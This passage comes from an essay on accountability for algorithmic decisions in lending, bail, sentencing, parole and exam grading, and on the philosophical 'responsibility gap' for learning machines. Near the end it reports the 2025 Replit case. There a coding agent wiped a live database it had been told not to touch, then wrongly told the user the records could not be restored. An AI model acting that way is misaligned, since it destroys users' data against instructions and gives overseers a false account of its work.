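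A valid procedure is less useful to someone who has been refused. Suppose a lender turns away everyone whose score implies a 12% chance of default. If the score is right, 88 out of every 100 would have repaid. Each of those 88 has a fair grievance in the ordinary sense, but none of their cases is evidence against the system, because it predicted that 88 would repay. Poon quotes a 1997 bulletin in which a federal bank regulator said that, where the score is the sole basis for lending, applicants with different scores are not "similarly situated". A lender could then explain a difference in treatment just by pointing to the difference in scores.

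The certification also does not cover the cut-off. The four conditions do not set whether a lender should refuse people at a 5% risk or at 10%, and the definition expressly leaves room for the lender's "business judgment". A woman with a 7% risk who asks why she was refused a loan may be told that the model is statistically sound, which can be true even if the same lender would have accepted her last year with a higher cut-off.

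### Reasons for a refusal

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refuses her, it must also give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

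The notice is most useful to an applicant when the lender has made a mistake. If the lender's records show the wrong address, or a namesake's unpaid debt, she can see from the notice where to look. If the records are right, she is not much better off, because she doesn't learn the points, the cut-off or how far short she fell, and so cannot tell whether another year at the same address would have been enough. The notice also gives her no way to argue that length of residence shouldn't matter.

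Legislators can do more with such notices. The 1978 hearing at which Fair testified was about a bill against credit card redlining, the practice of refusing people because of where they live. Poon traces the bill to a code that Fair Isaac had designed to give the explanations for rejections that the Act required. Giving those reasons had exposed something objectionable enough for the Senate to take up.

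Machine learning has made this duty harder to meet, because a model with thousands of inputs may not have four reasons that anyone can easily pick out. The CFPB responded with two circulars, which are published statements of how it reads the law. In May 2022 it said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In September 2023 it added that lenders could not simply tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would have to say more than "purchasing history".

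The circulars ruled out in advance the excuse that nobody can explain what the machine did. They were guidance, so they created no new duties, and new leadership at the bureau can drop guidance much more easily than a regulation. But the provisions they were based on have survived. The 2026 commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, and applies to every method of evaluating credit.

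### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could tell him only that it was the algorithm. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

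In March 2021, the department reported that it had analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, because men and women with similar credit records had received similar results. Spouses who shared all their money could still have quite different records, for instance if only one of them was named on the mortgage. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

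The customer was told "It's the algorithm" and got no explanation. That answer would not have satisfied the department, which obtained the bank's records and its reasons for individual decisions. So the bank did account for its conduct to a forum, and its account held up against the charge of discrimination. But it took a public complaint by a man with a large following to bring this about. Most people who hear the same answer on the phone have no regulator looking into their case.

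### Scoring and prejudice

The department could check so many decisions because the bank had made them uniformly and recorded them. This is the best argument for scoring. A prejudiced loan officer can find a different excuse in each file, and nobody may ever notice the pattern. Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, argues that a score applies one consistent measure no matter who makes the decision. Her point is a good one, though as a vice president of Fair Isaac she had an interest in making it.

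Sanderson recalled that in 1970 Household Finance's application forms had a space where staff marked applicants as Black or Spanish. One executive said he had a feeling that, other things being equal, a Black man would not pay as well as a white man. Isaac proposed testing this against the data. His team built scorecards with and without race, and the results were identical. Poon concludes that the scoring system that gave Black applicants no points was Fair Isaac's own work. Even with that system, an official could read the numbers out to a committee, which he could hardly have done with the executive's feeling.

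Poon is more cautious about Isaac's result. Household had files only on people it had accepted. If its staff had accepted only the Black applicants who most resembled its best white customers, the two groups would have repaid equally well, and the files would have contained nothing about the people it had wrongly refused. Sanderson also told her that race predicted repayment if one knew nothing else about the applicant, but added almost nothing once the other answers were known. A scorecard that leaves out race can therefore still refuse Black applicants more often, and Fair Isaac has said openly that it expects unequal approval rates as long as income, property and education are unequal.

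### The end of the effects test

Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a rule does not mention a protected trait but falls more heavily on one group. Until 2026, Regulation B allowed challenges to such rules under an "effects test" borrowed from employment law. As Poon describes the test, the applicant first shows that a practice has a discriminatory effect on a protected group. The lender then answers that the practice is related to creditworthiness. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the lender just as well and harm the group less.

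That last step could cover choices that validation misses. Two models may predict default equally well, and so both pass as statistically sound, yet refuse different people. Under the effects test, a lender might have to explain why it was using the one that refused more Black applicants.

The CFPB proposed to abolish the effects test in November 2025. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, CFPB (2026), appeared in April and took effect on 21 July. The bureau now holds that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The new commentary omits the older one's warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged under the effects test. A neutral factor now breaks the law only if it is a proxy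 that someone designed or applied intending to help or harm a protected group.

The legal question was never fully settled. A Federal Reserve lawyer who favoured the test wrote in the 1970s that Congress had endorsed it "almost as an aside". But the consequences for scoring are considerable. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes the test as a tool for weeding out unintended bias, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* objects to losing it. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule set aside.

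A test of intent makes most sense for a loan officer, who may have intended to discriminate. When software derives a model's weights from past accounts, the developers can often truthfully say that nobody intended the result. The lender must still validate the model and give reasons for its decisions, but under the bureau's current reading of the Act, it no longer has to justify choosing that model over an equally accurate one that would have refused fewer people from a protected group.

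### When prediction is not enough

State officials have been harder to satisfy about the use of credit records in car insurance. Insurers have used them to set premiums since the 1990s because people with poor records tend to cost more in claims. Barbara Kiviat studied the resulting disputes in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). Insurers cited the correlation between credit records and claims and appealed to actuarial fairness. Many policymakers accepted that the scores predicted claims but still wanted to know what paying bills late had to do with driving.

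Kiviat finds that policymakers wanted a causal explanation so they could judge whether people deserved higher car insurance premiums. If a bad credit record showed carelessness, and careless people also drove badly, a higher premium seemed reasonable. It seemed unfair if the record was the result of a divorce, an illness or a lost job. Several states let insurers keep using credit scores but required them to make exceptions for events like these.

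Bill Fair would have seen no difference between using a credit record in lending and using it in insurance, since it predicts something in both. Policymakers saw one because failing to repay old debts obviously bears on whether someone will repay a new one. They accepted a prediction more readily when it fitted their own ideas about responsibility, and they made insurers explain themselves when it didn't.

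## How sentencing and bail scores change what an error costs the official

A lender that sets its cut-off too low loses its own money. A judge loses no money if a defendant released before trial commits a crime, but the crime may be on the local news, and in much of the United States the judge has to stand for re-election. If the judge instead jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, the mistake is nearly invisible, because nobody can prove what that person would have done if released. A risk score gives the official a way to defend a release that turns out badly, so it may change decisions even when it contains no new information.

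### From parole tables to COMPAS

Parole boards had scores decades before lenders did. In 1928 the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois institutions. He sorted them by 21 factors, including offence, work record, father's nationality and "social type", which had categories such as "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well". A man got one point for each factor on which men in his category had broken parole less often than average. Of the men with at least 16 points, 1.5% had broken parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer. Every factor had the same weight, so a father's nationality could count for as much as a criminal record. From the 1930s Illinois employed actuaries to prepare such predictions for its parole board.

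The federal parole board's reason for adopting a table fits Porter's account. In the early 1970s, critics attacked the board for keeping people in prison without explaining why. It responded with the Salient Factor Score, which gave prisoners points for things like having few earlier convictions. An examiner combined the score with the seriousness of the offence to look up a customary range of months in prison, and had to give reasons for going outside it.

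Two later instruments differ sharply in openness. COMPAS, which Northpointe (now equivant) sells to courts and prisons, draws on 137 questions about criminal history, age, work, social life, drug use and beliefs, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel, 2016). Northpointe does not disclose how it weights the answers. The Public Safety Assessment, which a private foundation developed for bail decisions, uses only nine factors. The economist Alex Albright (2025) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that its designers derived whole-number weights from 750,000 past cases, so anyone with the facts can add up the score by hand.

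In "The New Penology" (1992), the law and society scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon described such tools as part of a wider change. They thought officials were losing interest in why a particular person had offended and turning to managing risky groups at low cost, and that the measure of success was changing too. The public used to judge a parole agency by whether its parolees stopped offending. If the agency is judged instead on how promptly it catches violations, sending many people back to prison counts as good work. An agency that answers only for things it can control has little to fear from those who hold it to account. Feeley and Simon described an outlook more than they measured its effects, but this point applies directly to risk scores, since an official can meet a target for using the score whatever happens to the people scored.

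In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt objected to accurate predictions as well as bad ones. If two groups offend equally often but police stop members of one group twice as often, that group ends up with about twice as many arrests. A score that counts arrests then rates its members as riskier, and officials watch them more closely. Harcourt calls this a ratchet, and shows that it also works when one group does offend more, because that group's share of the prison population outgrows its share of offenders. He adds that profiling can raise crime. If the people under suspicion have few ways to change their behaviour, while everyone else notices that nobody is watching and offends more, the extra offences may outnumber the ones that profiling prevents. An official who checks only whether high scorers are rearrested more often would find neither problem.

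### State v. Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to taking the car, and received a six-year sentence. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation.

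In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check his COMPAS scores because Northpointe treated its weights as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him, and that COMPAS took account of sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the public records used in the scores. Like a lender's notice to a refused borrower, this would have helped him catch a mistake in the record, but not question the weight Northpointe gave any answer.

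Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At the hearing, the court repeatedly asked both sides how the instrument worked but got few answers. It had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

The court did require every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings:

- The company's claim of secrecy prevents disclosure of how it weighs the factors.
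- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend.
- Nobody had yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population.
- Some studies had raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.
- Its developers meant it for corrections staff making decisions after sentencing.

It also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may still use it to find offenders bound for prison who could safely be sent elsewhere, to judge whether someone can be supervised in the community, and to set the terms of probation, as the ABA Journal explains in *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

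The decision depended heavily on the finding that Loomis's scores were not "determinative". The trial judge had said he would have given the same sentence without them, and *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by the vendor, equivant, stresses that other factors supported it. But nobody can test the judge's claim by rerunning the hearing without the scores. There is little reason to show judges scores that never affect sentences, and if scores sometimes do, they decide close cases. Montgomery Ward's defence of its scorecards had the same flaw. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, told ProPublica in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will of course make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

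The ruling keeps the judge answerable, since a Wisconsin judge cannot justify a prison term by saying that COMPAS required it. But it also means that nobody has to justify COMPAS, because Northpointe was not a party to the case, the judge did not know the weights, and the score officially did not determine the sentence.

### The price of a wrongful release

Albright has proposed an explanation for how a score can influence a judge who already knows all the information it is based on. In a simple version, the judge considers a wrongful release nine times as bad as a needless detention, and the defendant has a probability p of committing a crime or missing court if released. Releasing her has an expected loss of 9p and detaining her has one of 1 − p, so the judge releases her if p is below 10%.

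Now suppose the state recommends release. If the defendant then commits a crime, the judge can say that he followed official advice, and some of the blame goes to whoever gave it. If this cuts the weight of a wrongful release from nine to four, the judge releases her whenever 4p is less than 1 − p, and the limit rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk is now released instead of jailed, although the judge has learned nothing new about her. If the state instead recommends detention, a judge who releases someone risks more blame than he would with no advice. If that raises the weight to 19, the limit falls to 5%.

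Albright's own model differs in one detail: it penalizes the judge for every detention, not only needless ones. It leads to the same prediction. She calls the effect a reduction in "liability", which in her model means damage to the judge's reputation, not a legal duty to pay.

Her direct evidence that judges think this way is anecdotal. Judges in New York City have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill, and part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

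### Kentucky's natural experiment

Testing the idea is difficult because states usually introduce a score and a recommendation together. Kentucky introduced the score first. Its pretrial officers rated defendants on a checklist, with 0 to 5 points counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of an arrest, an officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, while the scoring method stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

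The recommendation followed automatically from a risk level already available to judges, so it should have made no difference if they wanted only information. If it also protected them from blame, they should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, with no change for high-risk defendants. Albright compared the groups in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Relative to the high-risk group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%.

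Part of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have been doing before. To correct for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Defendants just on the low side were 7.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law and 9.9 points more likely after it. She infers that judges had already been hearing the level in about 80% of cases. She then compared the gap at the boundary between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation stops, before and after the law. After the correction, the recommendation by itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points from a base of 16%, an increase of 30% to 40%.

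Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that such people are low-risk, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is good evidence that recommendations affect judges, but weaker evidence about why. Judges may have followed the new advice because they respect the legislature, or because agreeing was easier than finding a reason to disagree. The paper's abstract describes the results only as "consistent with" milder consequences for judges who make mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), a study of judges facing partisan elections, gives some support to the reputational explanation. Just before a vote, the judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards,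 and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. Respect for the legislature doesn't easily explain why judges would follow these recommendations more often just before an election.

Kentucky's legislators also chose the cut-off openly. Before the law, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail, but the recommendation covered 90%. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice, but the state chose 14. A judge who followed the recommendation passed some of the blame to legislators who had voted on the matter and whom voters could remove.

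### What judges do with advice

Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, studied the same Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She also found a sharp change in the kind of bail judges set, which The Intercept (2020) puts at 13 percentage points in the first months. But the number of people who got out of jail rose only slightly, as did missed court dates and crimes by released defendants. Over time, judges returned to their old habits.

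Most of the conflict with Albright arises because she measures whether the judge demanded money at the first decision, while Stevenson measures who left jail. If 15 more defendants in every 100 avoid money bail but ten of them would have paid it anyway, only five more go home. The fading is harder to reconcile with Albright's theory, because the statute still contained the recommendation and judges could still point to it. Perhaps the recommendation was a better excuse while the reform was new and other judges were visibly following it, but neither study tests this.

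Sources also disagree about whether Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that it did, whereas Stevenson found no effect once she allowed for different trends in different regions. These findings can both be right. In an earlier paper on Kentucky, Albright found that judges in whiter counties had changed their practice more, which widens the gap across the state even if no individual judge treats Black defendants any worse than before.

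Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which scores people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences and recommends alternatives to prison for those at lowest risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants. There was no robust evidence that reoffending declined, and here too judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises their score, but judges have long been more lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may fully accept the prediction but think other things matter too.

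The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four criminal courts and watched about 50 hours of bail hearings. According to The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want*, he found that judges used the scores selectively. Judges relied on the scores to get through minor cases quickly, even when they doubted the method. They were wary of following a low score when the charge was sexual assault or violence against a partner, partly because they thought the instrument weighted such cases badly and partly because their own reputations were at stake. Some also cited scores to defend unpopular decisions.

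Esthappan's judges therefore support Albright on the motive but suggest that it has less effect in serious cases. A score may give a judge enough protection from blame to release someone in a shoplifting case, but not nearly enough in a rape case. In the arithmetic above, a judge who gives a wrongful release a weight of 99 has a risk limit of 1%. Cutting the weight to 49 raises the limit only to 2%, which would free hardly anyone.

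A new sentencing tool had almost no effect in Pennsylvania. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), the philosopher of science Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials there and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had weakened it until it mostly told judges when to order a report with more information about a defendant. Counties already had their own customs about when to order such reports, and judges were poorly informed about the tool. These factors mattered more than distrust of algorithms.

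Together, these studies suggest that advice changes the consequences an official faces for an error only under fairly specific conditions. Kentucky's recommendation named an action, applied on every phone call and had the authority of a statute. Pennsylvania's tool gave no advice on the sentence, so a judge who disregarded it had no departure to explain if the case went wrong.

### Comparing judges with the score

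Kentucky judges left a record each time they overrode the recommendation. As in lending, uniform records make unequal treatment easier to spot, which is a large part of the case for publishing risk instruments. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac report that judges vary tremendously in how closely they follow the recommendations. A harsh judge's claim that her cases were worse is less convincing when her colleagues see defendants with the same score and recommendation.

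A court can also use the record to see which judges are right to disagree with the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, mostly no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked. A court that kept such figures could ask the judges who did worse to explain their overrides, and could learn from those who did better.

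Supporters also hope that scores will reduce jail populations. Albright cites an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that if an algorithm made all bail decisions, jail populations could fall by 42% with no increase in crime. That estimate assumes judges don't make the decisions, and Virginia shows why the real reduction may be smaller. New Jersey almost abolished money bail and adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2017. The number of people in jail there awaiting trial fell by about 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, but much of that fall came before the new system started, and the end of money bail presumably contributed a lot. Still, an official score probably made it easier for judges and legislators to accept so many releases.

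Outsiders can sometimes check a secret instrument's scores against what happened later. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was rearrested over the next two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. Both statements were essentially correct, as a small example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will be rearrested and 20 of 100 in group B, and that in both groups a "high" label means a 60% chance of rearrest and a "low" label a 10% chance. Group A then has 80 people labelled high, of whom 32 will not be rearrested, and group B has 20 labelled high, of whom eight will not. Among people who will not be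 rearrested, 32 of 50 in group A, or 64%, are therefore wrongly labelled high, compared with eight of 80 in group B, or 10%.

When the underlying rates differ, no realistic instrument can equalise both measures, so someone has to choose between them, just as someone has to choose a cut-off. Northpointe had made that choice without any public discussion. Reporters could start that discussion because courts had recorded the scores.

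### Louisiana's parole law

Louisiana went beyond using scores as advice. State officials and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed its instrument, TIGER, with a $1.75 million federal grant to help prisons decide who needed counselling, treatment or job training. The parole board began consulting the scores in 2018, and at first they could help a prisoner. LSU describes a man who was released after 44 years partly because of a low score.

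Under the old rules, a panel could grant parole by two votes out of three if the prisoner met a list of conditions, including a low-risk rating. Otherwise, the vote had to be unanimous. In March 2024 Governor Jeff Landry signed the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which required a unanimous vote in every case and made the low-risk rating a condition for any parole. A companion law abolished parole for nearly everyone who offended after 1 August 2024, so the rating now matters mainly for people who were already in prison.

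ProPublica and its partner Verite News reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. One was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair, serving 20 years on drug charges. He had taken the classes the board asked for and kept a clean record. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. The score is based mostly on facts he can't change, such as his age when police first arrested him and whether he had ever broken parole, and doesn't include his conduct in prison. Seven experts told the reporters that no other state uses scores to automatically exclude prisoners from parole.

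The bill's sponsor, State Senator Patrick McMath, defended it on grounds of efficiency, saying hopeless applications were crowding out deserving ones. There is little support for this in the board's own reports, which show that the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

Releases have since dropped steeply. According to a later ProPublica analysis, the board freed 185 people in Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the previous two, while hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the earlier grant rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people, so the decline in hearings accounts for roughly three-quarters of the drop in releases. TIGER explains only part of the decline in hearings. The law also requires three years without a serious disciplinary offence, up from one, and the board's director points out that an earlier reform had already released many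 of the easier cases. The board confirmed that it cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores in the first four and a half months.

The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, last amended in 2025, still requires a low-risk rating from an instrument that the head of the corrections department has approved. In May 2026, ProPublica's promotion of *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* by Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara still described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm.

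That description somewhat understates the responsibility of the people involved. Legislators decided that a moderate rating should end a prisoner's chances, and a department head approves the instrument that produces the rating. Their names are on the public record, so voters can hold them to account in a way that Loomis could not hold Northpointe. A court may also do so, since several legal scholars told ProPublica that the law may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the crime.

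The parole board, however, is no longer allowed to release someone like Alexander, so it has nothing to explain to him and can't be blamed for releasing him or for keeping him in prison. Alonzo Allen, who had a similar record and was also rated moderate, did get a hearing in 2021. A board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong about him. Allen said he thought it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole.

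## From neutral instrument to independent agent

An insurer that calls its death rates indisputable facts is making an objectivity claim, meaning that it denies anyone's will influenced the decision. A company that makes an autonomy claim accepts that a will, or something like one, influenced the decision, but attributes it to the AI system rather than to itself.

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifying an action from excusing it. People who justify an action accept responsibility for it but deny that it was bad, while people who excuse it admit that it was bad but deny full responsibility. An objectivity claim is mostly a justification. A lender says it was right to refuse a loan because the score was right, although it doesn't quite admit to having decided anything. An autonomy claim is an excuse, and a company that makes one has usually conceded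 that something went wrong.

Critics therefore have to answer the two claims differently. To rebut a claim that a system is objective, they only need to find a hidden choice, such as the risk class or the cut-off. This doesn't rebut a claim that the system is autonomous, because the company can admit the choice and still say that nobody chose this particular act. Critics then have to show that the earlier choices were careless, which usually requires the company's own records. But calling a system autonomous also makes the company's product look bad, whereas a lender that calls its score objective is praising it.

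### England's exam grades

The British government made both kinds of claim about one system within two weeks. In March 2020 it cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to base grades on teachers' judgement and to keep their distribution as close as possible to that of earlier years. Teachers tend to grade generously, so these instructions conflicted. Ofqual built a statistical model to reconcile them.

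In each subject, a school sent in a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Except in small classes, the model did not use the teachers' grades. It took the school's recent results in the subject, adjusted them for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. Suppose this gives a class of 20 two As, six Bs, eight Cs, three Ds and one fail. If the teacher thinks five pupils deserve As and nobody should fail, the third, fourth and fifth pupils still get Bs and the last one still fails. Classes of five or fewer kept the teacher's grades, and somewhat larger ones got a mixture of the teacher's grades and the model's. This favoured private schools, which teach more small classes.

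Ofqual released the A-level results, on which university places depend, on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or about 280,000, and raised 2.2%. The share of A and A* grades still rose from 25.2% to 27.6%. It rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2.0 at comprehensives. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable for employers". Four days later, after protests, the government gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever these were higher. On 26 August Johnson told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

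The algorithm was a fixed formula that did not learn or change, although the word "mutant" suggests it had turned into something nobody designed. Ofqual had described it in more than 300 pages on results day, and it produced roughly the distribution the minister had asked for. People can therefore call a system autonomous even when it isn't. Ministers had to choose between a jump in top grades, which reached about 38% once the teachers' grades counted, and holding some pupils to their school's past record. They made that choice in the spring, and Johnson left it out of both his descriptions.

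Neither description protected the government for long. MPs questioned Ofqual in September, and its chair, Roger Taylor, testified that the regulator had first advised holding exams with social distancing, but Williamson had decided otherwise. By then Ofqual's chief regulator had resigned and Johnson had removed the education department's top civil servant, while Williamson kept his post for another year. MPs, the forum in this case, did get an account, but officials bore most of the consequences. One remark to schoolchildren is unlikely to explain that outcome.

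### Early warnings

Critics of computing had noticed both kinds of excuse decades earlier. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, worried about large programs that many people had patched over the years until nobody understood them. An organisation using such a program can no longer say what rules it is following and hardly dares to change them in case the program stops working. He called the belief that technology is inevitable "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

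One of Weizenbaum's examples is the secret American bombing of Cambodia. The Pentagon used computers to turn genuine strike reports into false ones, so that Congress would not find out. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later complained of having become "slaves to these damned computers", even though the computers had followed officers' instructions.

The political theorist Langdon Winner examined the wider fear of runaway machines in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took the fear seriously because he thought people do adjust their aims to suit the systems they have built. But in discussing Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, he blamed the inventor for abandoning the creature he had made. Winner also saw that large technical systems give everyone who works in them an excuse, and called them "vast webs of extenuating circumstances".

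Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, sorted the excuses into four barriers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996):

- **Many hands.** This is the same problem that Bovens describes in large organisations.
- **Bugs.** Programmers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, so nobody has to answer for a particular one.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** A clerk blames the computer, and the customer stops asking.
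- **Ownership without liability.** A software company claims the program as its property but disclaims responsibility for what it does.

Nissenbaum's main case was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, killing several of them. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards, tested poorly and been slow to believe the hospitals. She thought people could lower all four barriers, and recommended clearer standards of care and, for some software, strict liability, under which the producer pays for harm even if nobody was careless.

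### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias made a more radical claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that some machines put responsibility out of reach however well people behave. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what was happening and could control it.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that its makers did not write and cannot fully predict.
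3. For some of its acts, therefore, neither the maker nor the operator has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
4. The machine itself is not something that people can sensibly hold responsible.
5. So for those acts nobody is responsible.

Matthias supported the second step by going through the main techniques of machine learning. A programmer can point to the line that caused a mistake in an old-fashioned program, but what a neural network has learned is spread over many numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some mistakes, so its maker can't remove them all beforehand. The maker controls less at each stage, and the machine's surroundings determine more. One of Matthias's examples is a lift whose controller learns from its passengers' movements. He thought society had to either give up such machines,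 which he considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

Modern language models fit the second step slightly differently. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, so most don't keep learning the way his lift did. But their makers can't read the weights as rules either, and a model with tools will meet situations that nobody tested.

Claiming that nobody can be responsible for an autonomous machine's acts doesn't necessarily help the company that built it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow used a similar argument against autonomous weapons. He argued that armies should not use such a weapon if neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for a war crime. A company that makes this claim about its agent gives regulators a reason to keep the agent off the market.

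### Releasing something unpredictable

People hold dog owners responsible for bites even though owners can't predict every one. In *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe et al., 2026), a computer science professor compares AI systems to dogs, pointing out that someone who is bitten sues the owner, not the dog. The first step of Matthias's argument requires knowledge of the particular act, but knowing the risk is enough for many kinds of fault.

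Suppose a developer's tests show that its agent deletes something it shouldn't in one task out of 100,000. If customers run ten million tasks a month, the developer should expect about 100 bad deletions. It can foresee that total without knowing which customers will be affected, just as a life insurer can estimate how many policyholders will die this year without knowing which ones. A developer that releases the agent anyway has decided that about 100 bad deletions a month are acceptable, and it can explain that decision to a forum.

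The people in charge may also be able to prevent an act that they can't predict. Medsker and Virmani describe a 2025 case in which the investor Jason Lemkin tried out a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, although he had told it not to touch live data, the agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he could not restore them. Perhaps nobody at Replit could have foreseen that, but the company afterwards automatically separated development databases from live ones, which required no insight into the agent's reasoning.

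This answers Matthias for most of the accidents a careful developer would expect. But a developer may test thoroughly and restrict the agent's permissions, and the agent may still cause a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. In that case the developer did nothing wrong by releasing the agent, and calling the developer culpable would be unfair.

Institutions can deal with those cases by assigning responsibility in advance. A ship's captain answers for the ship, and a minister for the department, without anyone proving that they caused what went wrong. In *Norris*, the US Supreme Court similarly held Arizona responsible for pension tables that outside companies had drawn up. Strict liability assigns the duty to compensate in advance too. These arrangements don't show that the captain deserves moral blame, so Matthias could accept them and still say that a gap remains. But they give the injured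 person somebody to question and, if necessary, sue.

If a company names an engineer as responsible for an agent but gives them no power to stop it, the engineer becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they can't control. Making the developer or deployer responsible is fairer, because they can change the product, buy insurance or withdraw the agent.

### Several gaps

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that people have been arguing about several problems under one name. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) they separate them. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a patient is harmed:

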